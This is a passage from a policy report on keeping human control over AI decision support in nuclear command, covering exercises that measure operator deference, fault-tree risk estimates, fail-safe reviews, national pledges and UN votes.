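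A more useful log would record the officer's judgment before seeing the machine's answer, which evidence the officer opened, and whether the final decision differed from that initial judgment. People would have time to write this down during exercises and peacetime planning, but not during a missile attack.

### Mapping the machine's part

A reviewer could start by listing every function in nuclear command and rating each one on a scale of automation. For each function, the reviewer would also record which program does the work, who receives the result, and what other information that person can see. Repeating this after every upgrade would show where machines had taken on more of the work. Workshop participants made a rough start on this when they sorted uses of AI by risk and put planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier ones.

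A full map would need an inventory of more than 200 systems and the intelligence and conventional tools that supply them. It would still record what the designers meant people to do, which may differ from what people actually do. Level 5 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, where the machine acts once a person approves, covers both a commander who studies a plan for an hour and one who glances at it for 20 seconds. The levels also can't be sensibly averaged. If 199 functions stay the same and one moves from level 2 to level 4, the average hardly changes, even if that one function selects the president's options.

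Annett and Giordano go further with a table that matches each level of autonomy with the work people must do to stay in control. They wrote it for military AI in general.

| Level | What the machine does | What happens to human judgement | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | People keep analytical control but may trust the data too much | Interpret and check the output |
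| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts results | The presentation shapes people's views before they deliberate | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | People think less deeply and watch passively | Intervene at set points and hold compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within an approved mission | People defer because the system seems reliable | Build in limits and settle who is accountable |
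| 5. High autonomy | Directs its own actions in complex settings | Judgement is absent when the machine acts | Test before use and set limits in doctrine |

A reviewer can check each upgrade against the last column of the table. In the example of the president's briefing tablet, the fourth upgrade ranked options, which puts it at level 2, so someone should be able to question the assumptions behind the ranking. The fifth let software reassign targets during an attack, which fits level 3. Level 3 requires set points at which a person steps in, but there may be no time for one between a missile's failure and the next launch. If there isn't, the fifth upgrade fails the requirement.

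Annett and Giordano argue that risk rises when people's engagement weakens, and not simply because a machine has more autonomy. This is plausible, and if it is right, a reviewer can't judge how dangerous a system is from its level of autonomy alone. They offer no threshold for when an operator has become too passive, and they did not test the table in an experiment. A tool may also be officially advisory while tired staff treat its advice as an order.

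### Conditions for meaningful control

Meaningful human control means that a person has the information, time, understanding and power to change the outcome, though definitions differ. Lawyers and campaigners developed the idea mainly for autonomous weapons. Amoroso and colleagues extend it to decision support by adapting a 2021 position of the International Committee of the Red Cross. That position would require people to be able to judge whether a weapon is limited to lawful targets and to step in if it is not.

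In the extended version, decision-makers must be able to do four things:

- judge whether what the machine claims to have detected is true
- form a considered and well-informed view of its recommendations
- assess the likely real-world effects of acting on them
- filter the machine's information and advice

A reviewer could turn each of these into a test for a particular job. A duty officer might have to open the original radar data and decide whether a track is real before the report to the commander is due. A planner might have to find the options that the software left out and explain why it did so. Anyone who can't do these tasks in the time a real crisis would allow does not have meaningful control, even if their orders say they do.

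A president facing a missile attack would probably fail to meet these conditions even without AI, because nobody can both check a radar track and choose a response in seven minutes. A reviewer who looked only at the new system might therefore blame the software for a problem that launch on warning had already created. Testing the old arrangement in the same way would show which problems the software added. The conditions also set no minimum for being "well-informed", and officials who like a tool will tend to set a low one.

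Amoroso and colleagues propose three measures for meeting their conditions. Designers should design displays to suit the limits of human attention, slow the process before high-stakes choices, and flag moments when people are likely to rely too much on the machine. Commanders should settle who is responsible for what, from design to use. Training should teach people to operate the system and to question its output. An inspector can easily confirm that a warning label or a training course exists, but this is weaker evidence of human influence than watching an officer catch a mistake.

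### Testing the software and its users together

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes three kinds of test. Evaluators would measure how often a model confidently presents false content when given data like that it would handle in service. They would also measure how much operators defer to the model when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Finally, they would attack the model, for example by corrupting its training data or giving it inputs designed to fool it, and observe how the model and its operators behave.

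This is the most practical proposal so far because it measures people and software as a team, rather than scoring the model alone in a laboratory. The tests would need classified data and access to the officers who do the work, so outside researchers could not run them.

The memo is a fellow's proposal, not an official plan. It recommends that five organisations write the framework, including Strategic Command and the agency that maintains American warheads. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. They have the expertise, but Strategic Command also wants the tools it would be judging. The memo does not set a level of deference at which evaluators should reject a tool.

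### Forty disagreements

The most direct way to measure influence is an exercise in which the organisers plant errors in the machine's output. Staff first record their own judgement, then see the machine's output, and then decide. The nine-country aircraft study used much the same sequence. In a nuclear exercise, the organisers would also follow each objection up the chain of command to see whether it changed the final decision.

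The planted errors must stay well away from the live system, to avoid another alarm like the one in November 1979.

In a hypothetical test, a warning team has to decide whether a signal is a real threat. The organisers run exercises until they have 40 in which the team's first judgement differs from the machine's. The machine is wrong in 20 of these and right in the other 20. After a software upgrade, the organisers repeat the test with new cases of equal difficulty.

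| Result | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Human view prevails when the machine is wrong | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Human view prevails when the machine is right | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Human influence (human view prevails in all disagreements) | 30 of 40, or 75% | 8 of 40, or 20% |
| Machine errors accepted | 2 of 20, or 10% | 14 of 20, or 70% |
| Correct outcomes | 26 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
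| Decisions signed by a human | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The signatures show no change after the upgrade, and the number of correct outcomes hardly moves, yet the team's influence falls from 75% to 20%. The outcomes barely change because two effects nearly cancel out. The team wrongly overrules the machine only twice, down from 12 times before the upgrade, but it accepts seven times as many of the machine's errors, an increase of 12.

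Whether this is a bad trade depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If both are equally serious, the upgrade makes things slightly worse, with 16 mistakes instead of 14. If accepting a machine's error is ten times as serious as wrongly overruling it, the total harm rises from 32 units to 142. In a warning centre, the machine's error could be a false alarm or a missed attack, so the organisers should count false alarms and missed attacks separately.

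The number of correct outcomes also depends on how many errors the organisers plant. Suppose that in real service the machine is wrong in only ten of every 100 disagreements, and the team behaves as it did in the test. Correct outcomes then rise from 45 to 84, and the upgrade looks like a great success, even though the team still accepts 70% of the machine's errors. Two reviewers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same exercises, both with correct arithmetic. A report on the test should give separate rates for right and wrong advice, along with an estimate of how often the machine is wrong in service.

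Forty cases are enough to show a change this large. With 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share accepted is about 1% to 32% before the upgrade and about 46% to 88% after it, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall from 26 correct outcomes to 24 could easily be chance.

Because the test counts only disagreements, it can miss cases where software has filtered the evidence and led the team to the same wrong judgement as the machine. The organisers could partly solve this by giving a second team the original sensor data and comparing the answers. They could also switch the software off in some exercises to see whether the staff can still do the work. Both additions require money and officers' time, and the second team needs skills that may be disappearing.

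### Fault trees for a mistaken launch

Exercises measure how people behave when the machine is wrong, but not how much that behaviour adds to the risk of war. A fault tree can connect the two. An analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards through the events that could lead to it, marking which must happen together and which are alternatives. Engineers use such methods for nuclear power and spaceflight. Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that they can estimate the probability of catastrophes that have not yet happened and reveal routes that people might overlook, although applying them to nuclear deterrence is much harder.

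Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a tree of the events that could lead the United States or Russia to launch in response to a false alarm. On its main branch, a false alarm has to be serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers have to promote it to a missile attack conference, and leaders have to decide to launch. During a crisis, a lesser alarm that officers fail to resolve in time can take the place of a serious one. Another branch covers a terrorist's nuclear bomb that looks like an attack by the other country.

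On the main branch of the tree, if serious false alarms occur *x* times a year, officers promote a fraction *p* of them, and leaders launch in a fraction *q* of the cases that reach them, mistaken launches occur at a rate of *xpq* a year. The chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − *e*<sup>−*xpqt*</sup>. Exercises can inform estimates of *p* and *q*, which describe human judgement. If officers promoted twice the fraction of false alarms because they trusted new software, the software would have to halve the number of false alarms to keep the risk the same.

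Barrett and colleagues took false alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983. They put the yearly chance of a severe crisis between the United States and Russia at 0 to 6%, with 2% the most likely value. Most of the inputs were uncertain, so they ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from ranges like this one. The median result was a 0.9% chance of a mistaken launch each year, and the middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%.

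Such an uncertain estimate can't show whether a nuclear system is safe. It is more useful for comparing the system before and after a change, since many of the same uncertain inputs apply in both cases. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

| Change | Median yearly chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| One country lowers its alert level half the time | 0.7% |
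| Both lower their alert levels half the time | 0.5% |
| One country credibly keeps its missile submarines far from the other's coast | 0.5% |
| Both keep their missile submarines far away | 0.3% |

None of these changes involves AI. The workshop participants wanted officials to compare AI with alternatives like these before adopting it, and a fault tree could let them measure both on the same scale.

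The tree can also be used to test the claim that AI gives officers more time. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time officers need to resolve a lesser alarm follows an exponential distribution, in which most cases are quick and a few take very long. If the average is *y* minutes and the deadline is *w* minutes away, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is *e*<sup>−*w*/*y*</sup>. With an invented deadline of eight minutes and an invented average of two, that chance is 1.8%. If software detects the threat sooner and gives officers ten minutes, it falls to 0.7%.

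Amoroso and colleagues object that people must spend extra time checking the machine, because a system with an excellent average record can still be wrong in a particular case, and its reasoning may be hard to follow. If checking an opaque classification raises the average time to resolve an alarm from two minutes to three, the chance that the alarm is unresolved becomes 3.6%, twice what it was without the software. Once the average passes two and a half minutes, that chance is higher than without the software, even with the two extra minutes the software provides. Evaluators would therefore have to measure how long officers take to check the software's output as well as how fast the software works. They would also have to test the exponential assumption, which Barrett and colleagues list among those that need more data.

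The method's greatest weakness is the lack of evidence about how leaders respond to warnings. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one warning that had led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate launch, which was set off by a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. They also assumed that the Soviet and Russian systems worked much like the American one, and that the false alarm rates of the early 1980s still applied. NORAD had chosen not to release newer figures.

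A tree is also wrong if it treats connected failures as separate, as with the two sensors that shared software. The analyst would need to know which programs the systems share and give each one its own branch.

When Barrett and colleagues assumed fewer past false alarms in their model, the estimated risk fell by less than they might have expected. Fewer alarms meant fewer cases of officers correctly holding one back, and so less evidence that they would do it again. AI software that filters out most false alarms would create the same problem for future analysts, who would have little record of how people handle the rest.

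### Fail-safe reviews

Someone still has to gather these measurements, have access to the secret data and compare the results over the years. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent review of how nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes protections that such reviews are meant to strengthen, including coded locks on weapons, physical switches that prevent a detonation, and the rule that no one can launch a weapon alone.

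The United States completed its latest review in 2024, and Congress received a briefing on the results. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Failsafe Review* (2022), Congress required the defence secretary to set up an independent advisory committee to examine the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3, and the systems that warn of and assess an attack. AI inside a warning system would clearly fall within that mandate. A language model that an intelligence agency uses to summarise troop movements might not, even if the summary reaches the president.

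The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), by Isabelle Williams, calls for a new generation of reviews in every nuclear-armed state to close this gap. Williams considers a human in the loop to be too little protection and wants governments to find out where AI is already in use, including in intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations.

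Williams also thinks that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Reviewers can inspect a coded lock and expect it to work the same way next year, but a planning tool may work differently after a software update, or once its users have learned to trust it, even if nothing else in the system has changed. Reviewers would therefore need results from exercises as well as the design documents. The review team would also need experts in both AI and nuclear operations. Williams points out that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI.

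An independent review could compare today's system with the one from ten years ago, which the officials who approve individual upgrades usually can't do. The comparison is possible only if someone has kept the old results. Reviews are infrequent, so software that enters service a month after one ends might go unexamined for years, and reviewers would have to require further tests after major updates. An advisory committee can recommend changes, but the government decides whether to make them.

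A state can review its own forces without negotiating with anyone. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* describes a February 2023 call for every nuclear-armed state to do so, and the workshops that followed with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom. The workshops show interest among experts, but they do not show that governments will open their systems to reviewers.

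Diplomatic progress has been slow. The European Leadership Network (2026) urged the five nuclear-weapon states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe measures, in connection with the treaty's review conference that April. The conference ended without agreement on a final document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The European Leadership Network (2025) had warned that Russia and China might not reciprocate if Western states became more open about nuclear safety. Without such openness, each state would still gain from finding its own faults, but its rivals would not learn how much its leaders depend on machines.

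### Secrecy, staged crises and rare failures

A government has good reasons to hide the results of these tests. If warning officers accepted 70% of the machine's errors in an exercise, an enemy who saw that result would know that fooling the machine would usually fool the officers too. The public may therefore learn only that a test took place. Members of Congress with the right clearance could ask for more, but they would need to know which figures to request, and officials could most easily supply the number of human approvals.

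Exercises are also poor imitations of a crisis. The participants know that no missiles are coming, and a president may never take part. If organisers plant errors in half the cases, as in the invented test, the staff will soon become suspicious and check more than they would in service. Planting an error in one of every 50 recommendations is more realistic, but collecting 20 errors then takes 1,000 recommendations. Organisers can also plant only the errors they think of. Amoroso and colleagues note that researchers have found inputs that fool AI systems but would not fool a person, so the software's worst mistake may be one that no organiser would think to plant.

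Even a perfect record is weaker evidence about rare failures than it seems. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that is about 5%. So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Barrett and colleagues applied the same formula to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, which passed without a mistaken nuclear war between the United States and Russia. With the same confidence, that record shows only that the yearly chance of such a war was below about 8%.

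Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. A team that ran one exercise a week would need almost six years to complete 300 trials and more than 570 years to complete 30,000. Developers can run software alone through millions of simulated attacks, but they can't do the same with the officers who use it. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble a real attack and that the system stays the same throughout. The Pentagon wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their release, so it would replace the software long before a six-year test ended.

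If a loss of human influence is large, detecting it takes far fewer trials than proving that a system is safe. In the earlier example of five upgrades, the chance that staff would catch a serious error fell from 90% to 81% after the first upgrade and to 53% after the fifth. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the first drop, an evaluator would need about 240 planted errors before the upgrade and 240 after it. Comparing the fifth version with the original would take only about 22 for each version. An evaluator who compared each upgrade only with the version before it would probably miss every drop, but could probably detect the total loss with a much smaller test against the original system.

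## What promises of human control cover and what safeguards add

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but their published statements set no testable limit on how much a machine may influence human decisions. The statements also cover different parts of the process, and some cover only the final decision. If officers accepted most of a machine's errors in an exercise, their government would therefore not necessarily have broken its promise.

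### Which stages the promises reach

The broadest wording from nuclear-armed states dates from 2022. In a working paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same kinds of action, and applied this to presidential decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

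The word "informing" could cover warning and planning, as it could in General Cotton's later promise to the Senate. But only "critical" actions count, and neither document lists them. An official could decide that a program for sorting satellite photographs isn't critical because an analyst reads its output, even if the president's briefing later depends on it.

The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help interpret vast streams of data. This use is compatible with the 2022 promise if people still control the critical actions, but outsiders can't tell which of those streams count as critical.

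Other promises are narrower. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy guarantees "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, but this guarantee does not specify whether people or machines assess a warning. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording would allow machines to assess the attack and rank the responses, as long as a person chose one.

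In 2023, members of both houses of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban the use of government money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system". Unlike a posture review, a law would bind later presidents, but this bill would have covered only the launch.

| Text | Assessing a warning | Preparing options | Deciding | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 | If critical | If critical | Yes | If critical |
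| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | If critical | If critical | Yes | If critical |
| UK defence AI strategy, 2022 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| US bill, 2023 | No | No | No | Launch by an autonomous weapon |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | No | Yes | No |

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Texas National Security Review, Herbert Lin of Stanford University tests such promises with an extreme case, an entirely automated chain that begins with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. He thinks this chain would technically satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, although the human would know only what the machine had supplied. It would clearly satisfy the Biden-Xi statement. Whether it would satisfy the American promise depends on how much "informing" covers. Lin also finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes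 early warning.

### Why "human control" has no shared meaning

In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), Su, Wan and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found broad agreement that people should control nuclear decisions but little agreement on what this requires. One government may mean that a person must approve each action (a human in the loop), while another means that a person supervises the system and can intervene (a human on the loop).

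China and the United States define "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) differently. In China, according to Su and colleagues, the term refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems. The American definition also includes the infrastructure for all five functions of nuclear command. If both countries promised human control over their NC3 systems, their promises could cover different things.

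The United States also applies different standards to different weapons. For conventional weapons, a Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than requiring a human in the loop. Defenders of this wording say "in the loop" wrongly suggests continuous human control from launch to impact. But conventional and nuclear planners may use the same targeting tool, and the directive and the posture review would then imply different standards for it.

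Diplomats have worked out more detail in talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014. According to a 2024 UN report, states think an operator needs enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to use judgement, restrict the targets, area and duration of an attack, change the mission, and switch the weapon off. Much of this could apply to planning software. For example, an officer might need to be able to exclude an unreliable data source or carry on without the program.

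But states disagreed about how far to go even there. Russia objected to any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement", while Britain said the right amount would depend on the weapon and the circumstances. SIPRI (2026) compared how China, India and the United States apply human control, but official positions were so unclear that it had to rely heavily on technical journals, news stories and industry reports.

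Vague wording lets rivals agree to a promise of human control without revealing how their command systems work, but each can later say it has kept the promise, whatever it has automated.

### A sentence removed from the Political Declaration

In 2023, the United States tried to extend its promise to other countries by asking them to endorse a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI. An early version included a sentence on keeping human control and involvement in nuclear decisions, but the updated version of November 2023 left it out.

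The objection came from officials of countries without nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, they worried in closed meetings that the sentence might make nuclear use seem legitimate as long as a human ordered it. A government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons has good reason not to endorse a rule for how to use them. But dropping the sentence removed the only part of the declaration that dealt directly with nuclear decisions. In November 2024, the Arms Control Association still described the declaration as recommending a human in the loop for nuclear decision-making, which is true only of the earlier text.

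### The votes at the United Nations

Two years later, non-nuclear states returned to the issue with their own text, UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of whole nuclear command, control and communications systems. This covers every stage in the table and omits the word "critical". Each main demand applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which addresses the worry about legitimising their use.

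The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asked them to tell other states how they carry out these policies, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". The resolution is not legally binding.

It passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported it.

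The reasons varied. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and that China reasoned similarly. The resolution does mention benefits, but only for disarmament, such as better verification. Among the benefits it leaves out, Lin notes that AI could flag warning signs about people with access to nuclear weapons, such as money troubles or security violations, for a human to review. It could also recognise authorised staff by the way they walk. These are real benefits, but the resolution would allow them because it calls for human control and does not ban AI.

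The United States also changed its position on military AI more broadly. In a 2024 committee vote, only Russia and North Korea opposed a resolution on AI in the military domain, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted for that resolution but against a similar one in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning about a global regime to impose "centralized control over a critical technology".

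The wider resolution passed anyway and led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that this meeting was the first UN gathering on military AI and its implications for peace and security.

Other meetings have added little that binds nuclear-armed states. The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed wording on AI. At a conference in December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to The Times of Israel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of weapons*.

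The US-China dialogue on AI announced in September 2026 could be more useful for this purpose because the two governments have already agreed on a sentence. They could begin by saying whether "the decision" in that sentence includes the warning and the options that lead up to it.

### Russia and the states outside the treaty

Su and colleagues found in October 2025 that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not yet stated a clear official position on AI in nuclear decisions. Russia voted against Resolution 80/23, arguing that nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first.

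The best evidence of Russian thinking comes from Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces. He told a military newspaper in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because even the AI being introduced for routine tasks was not yet fully studied. Western researchers also report that Russian experts broadly favour keeping people in charge. But Karakayev's reason was practical and would no longer hold if the technology improved. An interview is also a weaker commitment than a joint statement by Russia's president.

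India's position has since become clearer. At the United Nations on 19 October 2026, Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like the Biden-Xi statement, this principle covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

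In 2024, Pakistan joined France, Britain, the United States and others in endorsing the Blueprint for Action of an international summit on military AI. The blueprint uses broader wording, referring to human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. Pakistan still abstained on Resolution 80/23, arguing that the text left out risks outside command systems and differences in how much each state discloses.

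Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so a promise about who controls them would confirm that they exist. North Korea voted against both UN resolutions in 2025.

### What other states could verify

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Lin doubts that agreements can do much, because any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can watch a country build submarines and missile silos, but they can't watch it develop AI indoors. Inspectors would have to read the code running on each computer, and the computer's owner could easily disguise the code's purpose.

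This is one of five principles Lin proposes. The others are that humans remain the most important element of nuclear command, that AI's risks depend on a country's whole nuclear posture, that states can reduce the risks of their own AI through restraint, and that AI can sometimes strengthen human control.

The principle of restraint matters most here, because a safeguard such as a fail-safe review can protect a country from its own mistakes even if nobody else can verify it. Verification matters more when a state gives up a military advantage and wants its rivals to do the same.

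| Safeguard | Main cost | Could another state verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that reaches people without AI | Duplicate equipment and staff | Hardly, since the software is hidden |
| Disclosure of AI in briefings | Time spent keeping records | No |
| A standing option to wait | Possible loss of land-based missiles | Partly, if the state removes missiles |
| Limits on automatic triggers | Less certain retaliation if leaders die | Only where the behaviour is visible |
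| Maintained manual skills | Salaries and exercises | Only by watching the exercises |
| Banned functions | Loss of any weapon that relies on them | Partly |

### Warning and briefing

The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise nuclear use. A person would have to carry information from one to the other. The separation would stop a false alarm from automatically becoming an order, but it would not help that person recognise the alarm as false.

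To check an AI's warning, a person needs evidence that has not passed through the same software. Lin suggests that AI should be separable, so that people can still work competently if it fails. In a warning centre, this could mean keeping at least one direct sensor feed and the staff to read it. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack for a real one, though this would have depended on whether it received the direct feeds that exposed the error.

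This safeguard requires a second set of equipment, software and trained people. A rival could see the radars from space but could not tell which programs process their data.

Disclosure would be less burdensome. Shanahan's proposal to label AI-assisted assessments would require a record of which programs contributed to each claim, and analysts would have to keep it up to date even when busy. Foreign governments could not check the labels in secret briefings, but a domestic inspector with the right clearance could choose a sentence from an old briefing and ask staff to trace it to its source.

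Lin adds three tests for where AI belongs. A use is less risky if companies already do something similar, if people can check the results against a clear right answer, and if an independent mechanism can limit the damage from a failure. Predicting when a missile part will wear out does well on the first two, because airlines do similar work and engineers can inspect the part. Judging whether an adversary intends to attack does badly, because nobody can check the answer in time.

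### Time to wait

A leader with a real option to wait has less need to trust the machine's first report. Proposals to provide that option include the delayed order known as "decide under attack" and changes to the forces. Lin points out that scrapping vulnerable silo missiles would remove the need to launch them on warning, though he takes no position on whether to do so. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution that draws attention to the dangers of keeping weapons on high alert.

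The risk of taking more time to decide depends on a country's geography and on how well its other forces would survive. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. With so little time, any useful assessment would have to be largely automatic, and a leader could gain time only by accepting that the first missile may land. Su and colleagues think the episode gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster.

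Waiting is also the safeguard that other states could most easily verify, at least in part. Satellites can confirm that a country has destroyed its silos, but not that a president has decided to wait. Su and colleagues see little movement toward waiting so far, and think states with launch-on-warning postures are holding to them more firmly.

### Triggers, skills and bans

Resolution 80/23 would rule out systems that start a nuclear decision by themselves, but it does not clearly cover automatic steps such as dispersing missiles. A state that gave up all automatic responses could be less sure of retaliating after its leaders died, which is the problem Perimeter was meant to solve.

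At a 2024 summit in Seoul, technology companies promised to be able to shut down a model if its risks became intolerable, and Su and colleagues suggest borrowing from that promise. In nuclear command, a shutdown switch could stop a response that had started by mistake. It would also give an enemy a target, because anyone who triggered it during a real war might prevent retaliation. A state would need to protect the switch as carefully as the launch order, and would probably not let foreign inspectors see how it worked.

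They also propose rules about what forces do, regardless of the software that directs them. The 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea and the 1989 U.S.-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities worked this way. A modern version might set rules for how underwater drones behave near submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Other navies could observe some violations without inspecting any code, but such rules would not cover a program that only writes recommendations.

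The Arms Control Association wants Congress and the executive branch to preserve human skills by making sure that modernised American command systems keep the old systems' several levels of human oversight and leave out unnecessary software functions. Keeping officers' jobs would not preserve their skills without practice, and the Pentagon's 2026 orders to redesign work around AI tend to reduce that practice. Foreign observers could watch an exercise run without software, but few governments would want to show them how their officers handle an attack.

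Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. These are not thought to be in operation, and bans are easiest to agree on before anyone has the weapon. The ban would include autonomous aircraft, drones and other vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, because a state could otherwise avoid it by calling its system conventional. The United States, which says it will keep a human in the loop, would give up little, but Russia might have to give up its Poseidon torpedo, which is reportedly both nuclear-armed and autonomous. Inspectors could confirm that a vehicle has no crew, but not how much its software decides. The ban would also not restrict the use of machines for analysis and recommendations.

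### A limit on the risk itself

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) favors limiting the risk over prescribing a human role. It suggests that states agree to keep the annual chance of an accidental nuclear launch below, for example, one in ten million, and that each state decide how to do so. The idea comes from American nuclear power regulation. In 1986, the regulator set a goal of fewer than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

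A limit on the risk of a mistaken launch could be stricter than a promise of human control, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI falsely reports an attack once a year. Automatic checks and operators each miss the error one time in 100, and leaders who receive the report launch one time in 100. The yearly risk is 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is already ten times the limit. If operators come to trust the machine and miss one error in ten, the risk rises to one in 100,000. Both cases keep a human in the loop, but only a limit on the risk would show that the second is worse.

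The proposal is weak on evidence, because engineers can test reactor parts thousands of times but nobody has comparable data on leaders who receive a false warning. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for a mistaken American or Russian launch is 0.9% a year, which is 90,000 times the proposed limit. That estimate is very uncertain, but even a much lower one would put the existing system far over the limit before anyone added AI. A rival also could not check the calculation, because it would depend on secret figures for false alarms and human errors.

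Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to calculate the risk of an accidental launch with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because a government that failed would have to admit that its promise of human control does not show how likely such a launch is.
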